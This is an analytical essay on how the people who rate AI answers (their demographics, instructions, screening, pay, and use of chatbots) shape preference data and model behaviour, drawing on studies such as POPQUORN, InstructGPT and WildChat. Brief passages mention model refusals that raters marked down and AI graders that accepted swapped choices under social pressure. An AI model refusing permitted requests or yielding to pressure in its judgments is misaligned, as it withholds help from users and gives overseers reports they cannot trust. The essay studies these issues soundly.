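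A second result from POPQUORN is less dramatic than it looks. Pei and Jurgens compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores earlier annotators had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. But each comment received only 8.7 ratings on average. In a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six of those came from White people and one from a Black person. An average of six ratings is much steadier than a single rating, so it would tend to correlate more strongly with the earlier scores even if the groups' views did not differ.

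The size of that effect is easy to estimate. If a single rating has reliability α, the average of *n* ratings correlates with the underlying opinion at

**√( nα / (1 + (n − 1)α) )**

Raters of these comments had an α of 0.29, which implies a correlation with the underlying average opinion of 0.54 for one rating and 0.84 for the average of six. Even if Black and White raters had identical opinions, a correlation of 0.66 for the White average would shrink to about 0.42 for a single Black rater, almost exactly what Pei and Jurgens observed. The difference of 0.29 points in average ratings is better evidence because having fewer raters doesn't shrink it in this way.

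In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge model answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypes and helpfulness. Each person rated five answers on all five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27 percent higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than White participants did.

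These percentages compare odds estimated by a statistical model, so the differences probably sound larger than they are. If a woman has a 50 percent chance of scoring an answer above a given level of toxicity, a man whose odds are 18 percent lower has about a 45 percent chance.

Group differences also vary by task, so a developer can't apply one general correction to a group's ratings. In the study by Ali and colleagues, where every prompt concerned gender, women rated the answers as more toxic than men did. POPQUORN did not find this pattern. Black raters found comments more offensive in POPQUORN, while Ali and colleagues found no effect of ethnicity on toxicity ratings.

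Some of these differences would disappear from preference data. If one group scores every answer half a point higher than another, both groups still choose the same answer from any pair. A study that reports average scores can't show whether one group rates more generously or prefers different answers.

### How well a demographic label predicts a rating

A real gap between group averages can still predict little about any one person's ratings. If ratings of the same comment typically spread by one point around their average (a plausible figure for a five-point scale), the 0.29-point gap in POPQUORN means a randomly chosen Black rater would score a comment higher than a randomly chosen White rater about 58 times in 100, leaving ties aside, compared with 50 if there were no gap.

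The share of variation that a label explains is smaller still. For two groups whose averages differ by *d*, with a fraction *p* of raters in one of them and a spread of *s*, the share is

**p(1 − p)d² / s²**

With equal numbers of Black and White raters and a spread of one point, this gives about 2 percent. Other characteristics add to that, but the total is still small. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier found that demographic and similar personal variables explained less than 10 percent of the variation in people's annotations in existing datasets of subjective judgments.

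Agreement within groups supports the same conclusion. Researchers usually measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues found an alpha of 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. Even among Black raters, who agreed with each other most, disagreement was 56 percent of what random shuffling would produce.

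Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, but they counted any difference as disagreement, even one between a 4 and a 5. Some of the disagreement must also be noise, since a tired or hurried person may rate the same answer differently on another day. About three ratings per answer are too few to separate this noise from lasting differences in values.

Training a model to learn what each group thinks doesn't easily solve the problem. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), the most direct recent study of the question, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models to predict individual raters' judgments on five subjective tasks, giving the models each rater's demographic details. Predictions improved, but mainly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. They learned little about how demographics relate to judgments.

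Zhang and colleagues' survey of five countries also found that most disagreement about chatbot preferences was within each country. In PRISM, even the American sample's favorite model won only 45 percent of the time when people saw it with up to three others. So a developer can't learn what women, conservatives or Black people want by hiring one rater from each group.

A characteristic that hardly helps to predict one person's rating could still shift a reward model, because the model learns from many raters at once. As a developer adds raters, their individual quirks tend to cancel, but a tendency they share doesn't. If the typical spread of ratings is one point, the average of 100 ratings from one group is uncertain by about 0.1, so a difference of 0.29 from another group's average becomes detectable.

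### Whether the difference reaches the model

Ali and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning the same models on feedback from different groups. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters, using equal numbers of ratings on each side. For each comparison, they used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven models ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

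The group that raters belonged to made a small but consistent difference. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences appeared only in the quality that people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not measurably change emotional awareness.

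In each comparison, training on the stricter group's ratings produced the model that GPT-4o-mini scored better. Liberal and White raters had given the original answers lower marks for emotional awareness, and women had given them higher marks for toxicity. Strict ratings may give training more faults to correct, so the result doesn't necessarily show that liberal and White raters teach empathy better. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more as White liberals would, in which case a model that suited Black or conservative users better could receive a lower score. A fairer test would have people from each group judge both models.

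The researchers' choices about the ratings usually had larger effects than the raters' backgrounds did. The table shows how much each choice reduced toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Choice | Version | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points, leaving out neutral ratings | 0.198 |
| Raters who disagree | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
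| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| | Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| | Keep only answers on which all agree | 0.039 |

On the same measure, women's and men's feedback differed by 0.035. Cutting a five-point scale to two points worsened the result by 0.044, and replacing all the ratings with a majority vote worsened it by 0.084. The training method mattered even more. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which has the model produce several answers and reinforces those that score above their average, reduced it by 0.020.

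The amount of data explains some of these results. Raters disagreed about most answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones throws away most of the training set and is unlikely to work well. But averaging, which also reduces several ratings to one, did almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging seems to benefit from counting a lone rater's strong objection, which a majority vote discards.

These figures measure how much toxicity fell, not whose values the model reflects. A method that reduces toxicity further might move the model towards a particular population's values or away from them. The comparison does show that a developer who recruits a carefully balanced panel could lose more through a crude rating form than they gained from the balance.

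The experiment's design limits how far its effect sizes generalize. All the prompts concerned gender, where men and women have more reason than usual to differ. The answers came from an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Raters therefore saw sharper contrasts than ordinary candidate answers offer, and their views would probably affect the model less if they rated ordinary answers. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so the comparison between White and Black feedback rests on at most 690 ratings from each group for each quality. The sample was also young, with 44 percent aged 30 or under.

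An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 Americans pairs of often toxic comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, and asked whether a moderator should treat both comments the same way. They combined the answers with an older dataset and trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's labels. If models learn a group's views accurately from its labels, each classifier should predict its own group best.

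Classifiers trained on a group's own labels usually didn't predict that group's labels better than classifiers trained on another group's. The classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's labels with 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 62.0 percent for the one trained on women's labels and 50 percent for guessing. For labels from people who were not White, the classifier trained on White people's labels reached 58.4 percent and the group's own classifier 55.6 percent. Some groups' labels were easier to predict, whichever group's labels the classifier was trained on.

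Lerner and colleagues trained these classifiers on annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, rather than on the annotators' own opinions, because the older dataset mostly recorded those guesses. Among the new participants, the guesses matched people's own views between 73 percent of the time (for LGBTQ+ people) and 90 percent (for those over 67). People asked to guess a common answer will tend to give similar answers. The groups' training sets also differed in size.

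The two experiments also measured different things. Ali and colleagues found that a model's average behavior shifted by a few points when the raters changed. Lerner and colleagues tested whether a model can predict the judgments of a group's members, which is much harder when those members disagree so much. Both results could hold for the same model. A developer that replaces one group of raters with another should expect a modest change in the model's average behavior, without assuming that most members of the new group will agree with the model.

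### The case of "delve"

The best-known claim about raters' backgrounds is that ChatGPT may have picked up the word "delve" from African raters. Alex Hern proposed this explanation in *The Guardian* in April 2024, after readers noticed that "delve" had become strangely common in scientific abstracts and other writing since ChatGPT's release. He reasoned that AI companies outsource much of their rating work to Africa, and that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

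Raters can plausibly pass a word on to a model by using it in example answers or by preferring answers that contain it. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the model's architecture or training text was responsible for its overuse of words like "delve". Their comparison of models was consistent with human feedback playing a part.

That supports a role for raters, but not for African raters in particular. OpenAI has not published where the people who trained ChatGPT's successive versions lived. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's contractors as mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled harmful passages for a filter, which gave them little chance to teach ChatGPT vocabulary. Evidence about Nigerian business English also doesn't automatically apply to Kenyan business English, or vice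 versa.

Raters anywhere, even those who never write "delve" themselves, might have produced the same result by taking formal words as a sign of careful writing. Even a slight preference could be enough. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains "delve", and that raters choose the version with the word 62 times in 100 when the answers are otherwise equal. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference to a score gap of 0.5. If the weight of the drift penalty, β, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the word by e^5, or about 148, so the word appears in 13 percent of answers. Once it was common in one model's output, developers who trained on that output would have passed it to other models.

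Juzek and Ward's small experiment with readers complicates both accounts, because people seemed to react to "delve" differently from other words that models overuse, and some may have already associated it with ChatGPT. A better test would give identical pairs of answers to Nigerian, Kenyan, Filipino and American raters, train one model on each group's picks, and count how often each model uses a long list of overused words. If Hern is right, the model trained on Nigerian picks should favor words distinctive of Nigerian English, not just formal words in general.

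Even a positive result would not show that the model had learned Nigerian values. Two answers can both "delve into" immigration and come to opposite conclusions. Ordinary candidate answers differ mostly in style, so raters can easily pass on a preference for certain words without passing on their opinions. Even if the word did come from Nigeria, models evidently didn't pick up Nigerian values with it. On the World Values Survey, Nigerians are among the more traditional and religious populations, whereas the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in English were nearly all secular and self-expressive.

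Style and values are harder to separate when a model declines to answer. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's participants rated answers lower when they contained phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and rated refusals lower still. A rater who marks down a refusal to discuss abortion may dislike its tone or may believe the subject deserves an answer, and the rating looks the same either way.

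## Instructing, screening and paying raters

A rater's choices may not reflect her own values, because developers tell raters what to reward, reject applicants who judge differently, and set the terms of pay for those they accept. Even if a developer recruited a panel representative of the whole country, the ratings could still mostly reflect the developer's own opinions.

### When instructions override a rater's views

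When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for InstructGPT, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they reversed the order. A contractor who believed that a chatbot should never help anyone make a weapon would have to favor the helpful answer when labeling training data and the refusal during the evaluation if she followed her instructions, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

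The rater still used her own taste in borderline cases that the rules didn't settle. Under the evaluation instructions, she was to consider which answer she would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help her.

Instructions can also favor one political side. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on documents in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the workers training its chatbot Grok to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A left-leaning worker who followed these instructions would have produced data that leaned right. The documents don't show how much the instructions changed Grok, and xAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without them. Most developers keep their current rating instructions private, so outsiders can't tell how unusual xAI's were.

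Critics sometimes speak of a "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which a few annotators decide how a model behaves for everyone. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues place that power with the annotators or with whoever writes their guidelines. The guideline writers probably hold more of it on any question their guidelines address.

Raters' beliefs about a model's abilities can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater should prefer the short road if she trusts the car's steering and the long one otherwise. In the paper's experiment, changing what human participants believed about a system's abilities changed their preferences. Similarly, a rater who would want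 a reliable chatbot to answer questions about medical doses might prefer that a chatbot send users to a doctor if she thinks it often gets doses wrong, and the developer would see only which response she chose, without learning that she doubted the chatbot's accuracy.

### What the developer hires raters to do

Coyne describes three roles a developer can hire a rater for: extending the developer's own judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority on the public's behalf. The role determines whether it is a fault to override the rater's views. Evidence can concern facts or the public's opinions, which call for different raters. The table pairs Coyne's example questions with suitable instructions and raters. Coyne doesn't discuss pay, so the last column extends the argument.

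| Role | Example question | Instruction | Whom to choose | Pay that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Pick what best fits company policy | People who reproduce the developer's choices | A bonus for matching the developer |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Judge from what you know | Experts | A bonus for accuracy |
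| Evidence about public opinion | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Say whether your community would object | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The same pay whatever they answer |
| Authority | Should the assistant say who won a disputed election, or decline? | Decide, as a representative, what the system should do | A random, representative group | A flat fee that makes it affordable to take part, with no dismissal over votes |

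InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Coyne cites Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It did not filter them by how often they agreed with its researchers.

Raters' authority is harder to find in practice. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a 2022 method that predicts how each annotator would label a comment, then lets the developer choose whose predicted labels count and in what proportion. This can guarantee a minority group some weight, but the "jurors" never consider the comment themselves. Coyne argues that raters gain authority only if they form a random or representative group and the developer consents to it, and jury learning requires neither.

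A developer can easily mix these roles by accident. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne suspects that many couldn't tell whether to apply OpenAI's standards, their community's or their own. Lerner and colleagues found that people's guesses about what others think can differ from their own views, so if half the raters report their own view and half report what they think others believe, the finished data won't accurately represent either.

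Coyne also warns about developers who present raters as the public's representatives but keep correcting them. These developers appear to share responsibility for a harmful answer while keeping nearly all the control.

Coyne's remedy is to use separate raters and instructions for each kind of question. This costs more, and someone must first decide which kind each question is, which can be difficult. For example, Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but assigns the question to a representative panel because refusing to answer it affects democratic legitimacy. A panel with real authority could decide that the model should not say who won. A developer that considers accuracy more important would give the same question to experts.

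### How InstructGPT's researchers screened applicants

Ouyang and colleagues labeled a set of texts and compared applicants' labels with their own. They looked for about 75 percent agreement, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. The law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group, so the researchers asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as soft and made the final choice subjectively.

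Coyne notes that these criteria conflict. An applicant who knows what offends a particular minority may disagree with the researchers because of that knowledge, and so fail the agreement test.

A simple calculation shows how strongly an agreement test can change a pool. Suppose that 70 percent of applicants are type A, who match the researchers' answers 85 percent of the time, and 30 percent are type B, who match 65 percent of the time. The test has 20 questions and applicants need 15 matches. If *p* is the chance of a match on each question, the chance of passing is

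**P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20**

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers match. This gives 93 percent for type A and 25 percent for type B. Of 1,000 applicants, 653 of type A and 74 of type B pass, so type B falls from 30 percent of the applicants to 10 percent of the raters.

A longer test makes this worse. With 100 questions and the same 75 percent cutoff, nearly every type A applicant passes but only about 2 percent of type B do, so type B makes up about 1 percent of the pool. Lengthening a test reduces the role of luck, which usually makes the test fairer, but here some type B applicants were passing only because of luck.

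Whether the lost applicants were careless or had different values depends on which questions they missed. Suppose that half the test has clear answers, which both types match 90 percent of the time, and half is about contested values, where type A matches the researchers' answers 80 percent of the time and type B 40 percent. The average scores are still 85 and 65 percent. If the developer scores only the clear half, both types pass at the same rate and type B remains 30 percent of the pool. On a contested question, raters would then pick the researchers' preferred answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the pool screened on the full test.

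A demographic report might not reveal the problem. If type B applicants are spread evenly across ages, races and genders, the screened pool will look as balanced as the original one.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether screening had skewed their results. They hired a separate group from the same suppliers without testing them, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more, 77 percent of the time compared with 73. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the screened contractors. The models predicted the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors in the training group.

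This suggests that screening did little harm on ordinary requests, but it is weaker evidence about contested ones. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better. A stronger test would have compared how the two groups chose between competent answers about abortion or immigration.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer that hires a mixed group of raters can still lose their disagreements if it pays per comparison. At 50 cents each, a rater who spends three minutes reading both answers earns $10 an hour, while one who skims them in a minute earns $30. The skimmer can judge length and layout but will probably miss a difference in values that appears in the fourth paragraph.

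Time limits have a similar effect on hourly staff. In the Communications Workers of America survey of American data workers, more than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Paying only for answers that match other people's is more damaging, because it makes honesty expensive. Suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B, that everyone knows this, and that the developer pays 50 cents only when a rater agrees with a randomly chosen honest colleague. A rater who prefers B expects to earn 15 cents by choosing B and 35 cents by choosing A. If everyone then follows the money, the data shows unanimous support for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70/30 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85, while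 a unanimous vote pushes the gap up without limit. (Raters may also misreport their views to sway the result, but here they do so only for the pay.)

A worker whose task is rejected can lose future work as well as the payment. Crowd platforms record the share of each person's work that clients have approved, and researchers often use it to decide who may take part. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) admitted only people with approval rates above 98 percent. Two rejections in 100 tasks would disqualify a worker, so a sensible worker who isn't sure what a client wants will give the answer she thinks the client expects.

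To catch raters who click at random, developers usually hide questions with known answers among the real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use such questions to motivate preference raters. It notes that ordinary comparisons have no correct label to check against, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes to real differences between raters. The hidden questions therefore need answers that don't depend on raters' values. Zhang and colleagues' trap questions meet this condition because each has only one relevant response. A hidden question about whether a joke is offensive would test raters' opinions instead of their attention.

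### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater paid by the task can also save effort by giving the task to an AI model. If she pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its pick, the developer records the chatbot's preference as hers. The developer also pays a person for a judgment that an AI grader could have provided far more cheaply.

No one has published a good measurement of how often this happens among people who rate answers for AI companies. The available figures come from survey takers on the crowd platforms where some developers and many researchers recruit.

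| Source | Platform | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% of 50 people probably used AI |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 83.7% of 49 people probably used AI |
| Keystroke study, May–July 2025 | Prolific | About 9% of 928 people probably used AI or other outside help |
| Stanford GSB | Prolific | Nearly a third of about 800 people said they had used AI for some survey work |

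The keystroke study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared what people typed with what they submitted. Its figure is close to Xu and Malkin's for the same platform. The higher figure from Stanford's Graduate School of Business is compatible with both, because it includes anyone who had used AI in some of their surveys, whereas the other two include only people who used it in one particular study.

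Fully automated participants seem much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes research that found very little sign of AI agents on most platforms. Mechanical Turk was again the exception. There, 16 percent of responses were apparently automated, though the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents.

The choice of platform therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that 30 percent of a pool prefers a traditional answer and that the chatbot always gives a secular one. If 9 percent of raters copy the chatbot regardless of their own beliefs, the traditional share falls to 27 percent, and if 84 percent do, it falls to 5 percent.

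In Xu and Malkin's survey on how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected AI users expressed different opinions from other respondents. About 30 percent of the answers that people wrote themselves included a call to delete the data, compared with 11 percent of the suspected AI answers. Suspected AI users were also less likely to support strict rules in the multiple-choice questions, but they may have answered those by clicking carelessly, without using AI.

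Preventing AI use is harder than forbidding it. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but they had detected only four users without the request, so the improvement may be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, AI use seemed to fall when they disabled copying and pasting, but 29 percent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

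Attempts to catch workers who use AI can also punish honest workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 39 percent had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers. They relied most on an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs of AI use, but neither is dependable. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users tended to take longer than other people, and some careful writers compose their answers in another program and paste them in.

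Most of these methods work only on writing. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to examine, so AI use would be harder to find in preference data than in surveys.

### Whether filters remove noise or people

Even without AI help, people often give different answers when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In 20 percent of a sample of 683 such pairs from PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw the same exchange, a greeting followed by a polite offer of help, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

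The researchers found similar swings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

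Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in such cases people often have no settled preference, and either answer arbitrarily or build an opinion from whatever catches their attention. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. They may have stopped paying attention once they had chosen, so this doesn't prove that they never had a preference. It does suggest that asking raters to confirm their choices will catch few mistakes.

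Ghafouri and colleagues report that when they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report a 13-point shift in average ratings.

Both numbers are easy to misread. The researchers divided raters at the median and set aside the less consistent half, rather than removing a few unreliable people. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In their detailed simulation, which took the majority view of five randomly drawn raters, 17 prompts flipped when the raters came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the simulation used all 150 PluriHarms prompts, 17 flips would be 11 percent, and only the two counts added together would reach nearly 19 percent.

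A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency can count a rater's deliberate distinctions between requests as inconsistency. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped different requests by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme relative to how much they varied overall. They did not compare repeated answers to the same question. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, and another scores them 10, 90, 20, 85 and 15 because she considers three of them harmless. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater counts as far less consistent, even if she would give the same scores next month.

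Less consistent raters were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as unstable raters pulling the results towards leniency. But the correlation could also arise because people who consider a whole category of requests dangerous rate everything in it alike, while people who judge case by case give some low scores. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters would remove people with a more permissive view of harm, along with some who were guessing.

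Demographics barely predicted inconsistency, which the researchers take as a sign that it isn't concentrated in particular groups. This shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a filter can preserve every demographic group's share of the pool and still remove most of the people who hold a particular opinion, as with the type B applicants.

Repeating questions would separate the two explanations better. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5 percent of a $5,000 project adds $250. The developer could then discard answers that raters change and keep consistent ones, however unusual. It should also compare the average opinion before and after filtering. If the errors were random, removing them would make the estimates more precise without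 consistently shifting them toward one side.

Developers can't rely on a reward model's accuracy alone to reveal bad data. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal in small reward models, which suggests that training tolerates a fair amount of noise. But the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed.

### Written principles and AI graders

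An AI grader has no wages or job to lose, and using one makes grading almost entirely an extension of the developer's own judgment. If the developer dislikes the grader's decisions, it can rewrite the instructions until the grader decides as the developer would, without the resistance that 40 contractors might offer.

The match is never complete, because a grader's interpretation of a principle still depends on its training. Graders can also be as suggestible as people. Wu tested 15 language models as judges. They almost always detected a swapped choice when their earlier reasoning was visible, but missed more than half of the swaps when Wu removed it. Under explicit social pressure, nearly all accepted the swap.

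Company employees write the documents that matter most. Anthropic's staff led the work on its current constitution, though the company says it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which its employees first published in May 2024 and have revised several times. OpenAI said at the time that it would use the document to guide its researchers and human raters. It has since trained models on the text of its safety rules, using a grading model that is given those rules when it scores answers.

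Publishing these documents lets outsiders see what the company intends, which they can't do with most instructions to raters, but it doesn't give them a say in the contents.

### What happened when companies asked the public

Both companies have experimented with asking the public for its views. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot and to add their own. They kept the statements with support across the main opinion groups, turned them into principles, and trained a small model on them.

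About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and described good behavior to encourage more often than bad behavior to avoid. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias on a standard test. The two models had similar political leanings.

That similarity may come partly from the selection rule. The organizers left out statements that divided the participants, such as one that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and another that individual liberty should come before collective welfare. Principles chosen this way are unlikely to settle the questions people disagree about most. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to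 the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general rules. In August 2025 it reported that more than 1,000 people from several countries had ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with what the Model Spec would recommend and found broad agreement. It turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. It did not adopt looser rules on political content tailored to individuals, citing the risks, and it put off a change on erotica.

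In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's participants supplied evidence about public opinion, and the company kept the authority to decide whether to act on it. Anthropic went further by training a research model on the principles its participants had agreed on, but it alone decided which of those principles to use in Claude. Either exercise would have given the public authority only if the company had committed in advance to using the result in the models it sells.

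## Accepting donated work, conversations and ratings

Developers can avoid paying raters by using donated data. Some donors volunteer to write or rate for a project they believe in. Others let a website publish their conversations in exchange for a free chatbot. Most donors have probably never thought of themselves as donors, because a company trains on their chats unless they change a setting.

### Volunteers who write and rate

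The open-source project OpenAssistant set out to give researchers the kind of training data that companies kept private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers helped to write, label and rank 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The project surveyed its contributors through the chat service Discord, and of the 270 who replied, 89.1 percent were men and the median age was 26. The survey probably reached the keenest volunteers, but they also tend to supply the most data.

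A volunteer project draws its contributors from the people who hear about it. Spanish was the second most common language in OpenAssistant's data, after English, which the researchers attribute to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

The volunteers also worked under instructions, much as contractors do. They were supposed to rank answers on accuracy and helpfulness, not on personal beliefs. When answering a question about the assistant's opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints.

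Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, asked volunteers for example answers in languages underrepresented in most training data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. About 68 percent of the users were men and 28.5 percent were women, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had the most users, with 346.

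Despite these totals, some languages had very few contributors. The median language had 15. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had one active contributor each. Since example answers usually change a model's positions more than ratings do, a developer who fine-tunes on Aya's Zulu data gives one person a great deal of influence over how the model answers Zulu speakers.

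Volunteers can supply things that a developer wouldn't know to ask for. Aya's Telugu contributors added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find, and some people wrote with their grandparents. Singh and colleagues describe the contributors' motives as community, identity and social justice. But a project that depends on goodwill can suddenly lose its contributors for a language, as happened when a group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing because civil war broke out.

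### Free access in exchange for conversations

In April 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Cornell University began offering free access to OpenAI's models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project had gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses by May 2024. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of the data, Russia for 15.6 and China for 10.0. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that users gave no ratings in the largest public release, which runs to July 2025.

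The terms of the offer affected who used the service. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users may have had lower incomes, lived where ChatGPT was banned, or wanted to get forbidden material from the model. Zhao and colleagues report that they hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and that links to it spread on Reddit. In a sample of English conversations, 62 percent began with a request for help with writing, often creative writing. One prompt designed to make the model write explicit stories appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

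*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the period studied, simple factual questions made up 49 percent of tasks on Copilot and 17 percent on WildChat, while requests to generate text made up 12 percent on Copilot and 55 percent on WildChat. Copilot came with a search engine, which probably explains part of the gap. But WildChat's users also resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones, so developers would probably be wrong to treat WildChat as representative of ordinary chatbot use. WildChat still influences models, as its effect on their neutrality about immigration showed.

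Public comparison sites collect ratings through a similar exchange. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. The site then reveals the models' names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes by April 2025. Because voting is optional, the data reflects people's decisions both to use the site and to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out.

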